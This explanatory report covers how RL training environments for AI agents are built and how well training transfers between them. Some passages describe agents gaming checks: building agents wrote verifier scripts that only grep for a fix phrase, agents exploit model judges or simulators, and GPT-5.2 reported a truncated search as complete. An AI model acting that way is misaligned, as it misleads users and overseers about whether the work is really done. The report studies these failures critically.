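Simulated users could reduce the need for live data. Naous and colleagues trained models on real conversations to play the user and rate the assistant's response at each turn. In reinforcement learning, these ratings worked as well as rewards from a separate model judge and cut the computation by more than half. The method still needs records of real users, and a simulated user that imitates people accurately may also repeat their mistakes, such as thanking the agent for a booking that doesn't exist.

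## The environments in which agents are trained

A simulated user is only one part of a training environment. Someone also has to build the rest, and an agent can learn things in the environment that don't hold outside it.

### The parts of an environment

Suppose a company wants to train an agent to handle refunds. The environment needs five parts:

- a starting state, such as a database of customers, orders and warranties
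- tools, such as functions that search the orders or process a return
- a task, such as a message from a customer whose graphics card has failed
- a verifier, which scores the attempt
- a reset, which restores the starting state before the next attempt

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build environments. They found that the industry uses the terms "task" and "environment" loosely and often sells the two together. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

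The reset matters because GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. If the first attempt issued the refund and nobody reversed it, the second attempt would face a different problem. Resetting can take a lot of engineering. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a framework for training agents in many environments at once. For WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, they had to add a function that restores every web server after each attempt. They also fixed memory leaks that had made long training runs unstable in two simulated worlds.

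Companies rarely train agents in a real workplace, because a payment or an email can't be taken back. Training also needs thousands of attempts, including repeated attempts at the same task, and a company can't process one customer's refund 16 times. The outcome that matters most, such as whether the customer buys again, may not be known for months. Companies such as Cursor do train models on live use, but each request normally gets only one attempt, so there are no other attempts at the same request to compare it with.

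### Tasks from real code changes

Software projects are a cheap source of tasks, because programmers often submit a fix together with tests for it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, turned these submissions, called pull requests, into training tasks:

1. A language model separates the fix from the tests. The system discards pull requests that have no tests.
2. A building agent adds the tests to the old code, installs the software that the project needs and writes a short script to serve as the verifier.
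3. The system runs the script on the code with and without the fix. The script must pass with the fix and fail without it, or the agent has to try again.
4. Another model reads the script and rejects it if it doesn't really run the code.

The last check is necessary because some building agents also cheated, by writing scripts that only searched the source files for a phrase from the official fix. Such a script can tell the two versions apart, but it would reject a correct repair with different wording and accept a broken one that contained the phrase. In a test on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that told the versions apart 85.0% of the time, but it did so without this kind of trick only 77.8% of the time.

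Chen and colleagues filtered 33.3 million pull requests down to 807,693 tasks from almost 53,000 repositories. The collection in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) had 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories. The main cost is computing, since each build runs on its own virtual machine.

The typical fault in these tasks, as in SWE-bench, is that the tests don't match the request. Running the script with and without the official fix can't reveal this. Chen and colleagues report that some of their tasks have ambiguous descriptions or tests that don't fit the descriptions. Their automated quality judge, which was right on 79% of human-labelled tasks, rated the collection about as good as an earlier one, SWE-rebench. SWE-rebench is a modest standard, given how many faults the audit of SWE-Gym found in tasks of the same kind.

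The tasks are still useful for training. Reinforcement learning on them raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual from about 32% to a peak of 42.0%, though reporting the peak somewhat overstates the gain.

### A workplace built by hand

Office work rarely leaves behind anything like a code fix with its own tests, so people have to write the tasks. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, where the agent works in customer support. The shop has more than 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and promotions, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the shop.

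The designers included some of the awkwardness of real software. One search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't warn that there may be more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all of a product's November orders, it got ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

Experts wrote a rubric for each task, with criteria such as noticing that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card. A model judge reads the agent's final response, and the reward is the share of criteria the response meets. An agent might therefore earn credit for a return it only claims to have processed. A simulated shop also contains only the complications its designers thought of.

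Worlds like this are expensive. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, so the 1,000 training tasks in Corecraft would cost between $200,000 and $2 million at those prices. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, a copy of a website costs about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack. Another complained that many copies are too buggy to be useful. An agent trained in a buggy copy may learn to work around faults that the real product doesn't have.

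Mehta and colleagues used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion weights. The model went through the training tasks once, making 16 attempts at each.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corecraft tasks kept out of training | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
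| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Toolathlon is the most interesting outside test because its 108 tasks include some that have little to do with computer parts, such as managing cloud servers and grading students' assignments. The trained model solved 19 of the tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training.

Mehta and colleagues, who work for Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, attribute their results to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. They didn't train the same model in a cruder or less varied environment, so the experiment can't show which of these properties mattered, or whether any did.

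### A model that plays the user or the world

Corecraft includes simulated customers. A language model can play a customer from a short description of the person and the problem, and can answer questions that a script's writer might not have foreseen. This requires an extra model call at every turn. Simulated customers may be more patient and explicit than real ones, and an agent can come to rely on that. Training the simulator on real conversations, as Naous and colleagues do, should reduce this problem.

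A model can also stand in for the software by predicting what each command would print, so nobody has to install or copy the real program. To do this, the model needs to have learned how software responds. Chen and colleagues trained one of their models to do this as part of making it better at programming, not to build a simulator. They used 500,000 successful repair attempts without the usual masking of tool outputs, so the model learned to predict the shell's output as well as the next command.

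A language model used as a simulator may produce false results. If it reports that a broken repair passed its tests, training rewards the broken repair. Its output may also contradict earlier steps, for example by omitting a refund made fifty steps before, which a real database would have recorded. Over thousands of updates, the agent could learn to produce commands that tend to get favourable results from the simulator, just as it can learn to exploit a model judge.

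### Training on the live web

Another way to avoid building copies of websites is to train agents on the real ones. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, did this with a model of 4 billion weights that operates a browser by looking at screenshots. Typical web tasks involve finding a product or a piece of information, so there is little to undo afterwards.

The model first learned to imitate 412 successful attempts by a larger model, then was trained with reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks. Its average success rate on three sets of live web tasks was 39.3% before training, 52.0% after imitation and 68.4% after reinforcement learning. The main run used about 54,000 attempts and 300 hours of GPU time, far less than Pu and colleagues' run on AppWorld.

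On real sites, an attempt can fail through no fault of the agent, because pages change, pop-ups cover buttons, connections fail and some sites block automated visitors. The researchers left out unstable sites, retried failed page loads and recorded whether the site or the agent had caused each failure. They also dropped any group of attempts that all got the same reward, which removed most of the groups where a site had stopped working. In the official tests, they used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs. Some companies object to AI agents. Barber and Denain mention that Amazon blocks most of them and has sued Perplexity over its shopping tool.

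A real site also doesn't indicate whether the agent succeeded, so the reward has to come from a judge. Using GPT-4.1 as the judge cost about $545 per training run. When the researchers replaced it with a small model that had no special training, the agent's rewards rose but its real success rate fell well below that of the other runs. A judge of the same size, trained on 12,500 of GPT-4.1's verdicts, worked as well as GPT-4.1, with an average of 68.3%. But this shows only that the small judge copied GPT-4.1 well, and the agent may still have learned to exploit mistakes that both judges make.

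### From easy tasks to hard ones

Training carries over well between tasks in the same environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only the easier half of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated shop. Its score on the harder tasks rose from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached when trained on hard tasks.

Wang and Ammanabrolu found that training on simple text adventure games only partly prepared a small model for harder ones. The training games had two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest. In games with four times as many rooms and objects, the model's success rate rose from 3% to 27%. Adding only rooms to the training games brought it to 51%, as high as training on the larger games themselves. But when the quest was twice as long, the model trained on short quests succeeded only 12% of the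 time, compared with 59% for a model trained on long ones. Skill at searching rooms apparently carried over much better than the ability to follow a longer plan.

Variety within an environment also helped. On ALFWorld's household chores, a model trained only on picking up and placing objects solved 63% of new chores of that type. A model trained on the same amount of data from a mixture of four types of chores solved 82% of the new pick-and-place chores.

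### From one environment to another

Transfer to a different environment is much weaker. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The rows are the training environments, and the columns are the test environments.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
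| WebShop (shopping) | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA (questions with search) | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the score by an average of about 41 points in the training environment and about 3 points in the others. The model got worse in five of the twenty cases where the training and test environments differed. The largest loss came from training in BabyAI, which cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step, so the model may have learned to pick from a list and then struggled in WebShop, which doesn't offer one.

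Wang and Ammanabrolu saw a more severe failure when they trained models to imitate solutions in ALFWorld and then used reinforcement learning on text adventures, or the reverse. Performance quickly collapsed in both directions, probably because habits from the first environment conflicted with the second.

Such losses don't seem inevitable. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in several environments one after another, it forgot little of what it had learned earlier, and training on a mixture of environments gave good results overall. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that having the model reason step by step during reinforcement learning helps it keep its abilities in other areas. Imitation training beforehand also protected old skills, but it weakened transfer to areas that the imitation data didn't cover.

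In the same study, an environment's realism mattered less to its usefulness for training than how much information each state contained and how much planning the tasks required. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, improved performance in a simulated science laboratory more than training on ALFWorld's more realistic household chores did.

### Larger models

The results for very large models are more encouraging. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke anything the existing tests covered.

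The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, including two that used harnesses it had never trained in. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, it rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects take hours and are far larger than any in its training, it solved five of the 20 tasks, up from one. The SWE-Marathon sample is small, but the gains across all the benchmarks together are too large to be chance.

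In the DeepSWE benchmark, where the task is to add features to existing software, the model's typical failed attempt before training still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On tasks it solved only after training, the model met every requirement, tested its work against the request rather than against its own code, and kept existing features working. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to finish work properly but gained little new knowledge of programming.

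That would also explain transfer between quite different jobs. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model trained on long office tasks that involved no programming. Mehta and colleagues report that its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. A model that has learned to reread the instructions before submitting a report may well do the same before submitting a program.

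All three positive results for large models come from Surge AI, and the published gains are only on tests of coding, tool use and customer service. Those tests wouldn't reveal a loss in some unrelated ability, like the loss that followed training in BabyAI.

### Scale and spending

Developers train large models in many environments at once. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* reports that the company trained its open model Nemotron 3 Super with 21 verifiers and 37 datasets, generating about 1.2 million attempts. That averages about 57,000 attempts per verifier, roughly as many as OpenWebRL used to train one small web agent.

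There is no reliable total for what companies spend on environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year, though its actual spending may differ. They found that single contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) gives an estimate of $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese labs' spending with American data companies, but that figure covers many kinds of data.

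Other signs point to rapid growth. In February 2026, a product head at the data company Scale AI said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Mercor, which sells expert data and environments, raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*).

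Buying a task often costs less than training on it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, or $480 per training run. Five runs bring the total to $2,400. Mechanize argues that labs should pay for good tasks because bad ones waste this compute. The argument makes sense, but the token price looks like one that customers pay, so a lab's own cost is probably lower. Mechanize also benefits if labs pay more for tasks.

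Sellers of environments can spread their costs over several buyers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that Chinese labs buy some of the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know those work. It also reports that American labs may pay four or five times as much for exclusive use. When competing companies train models in the same environment, the models may pick up the same habits, including the same ways of cheating if the verifier is faulty.

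### General agents or specialists?

One view is that training in enough varied environments will produce an agent that can handle almost any job. Mehta and colleagues' models improved on work that looked quite different from their training, which supports this view. The opposing view is that agents mostly get better at tasks like the ones they practised. Chetan Rane, Scale AI's product head, told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens "but there are fundamental limitations". Rane also says models from different companies already differ more than they did a year earlier, as some labs concentrate on coding and others on business customers.

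Commercial interest doesn't clearly favour either view. If training transfers widely, each environment is worth more, and if it doesn't, labs have to buy one for every kind of work. The labs' purchases suggest that they don't rely on wide transfer yet. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which it probably wouldn't have done if practice on a dozen sites had been enough.

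The experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Xi and colleagues' models had 3 or 7 billion weights and were initially bad at most of the tasks, so they had to learn basic things, such as how a particular shop works, that are of little use elsewhere. GLM 4.6 and Kimi K2.7 Code could already do much of the work, so training could improve habits that are useful in almost any job, such as checking a result or reading to the end of a list. If this is right, broad training will make strong models more dependable across many jobs but won't teach them a new kind of work.

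Nobody has tested this explanation directly. The large and small models also differed in their training tasks, rewards and benchmarks. No experiment here trained the same large model in one, ten and a hundred environments, with the same number of attempts in each case, and then tested it on work unlike any of them. Until one does, a developer with a particular job in mind has good reason to train the agent on similar tasks with the same tools, and to test its other abilities afterwards.
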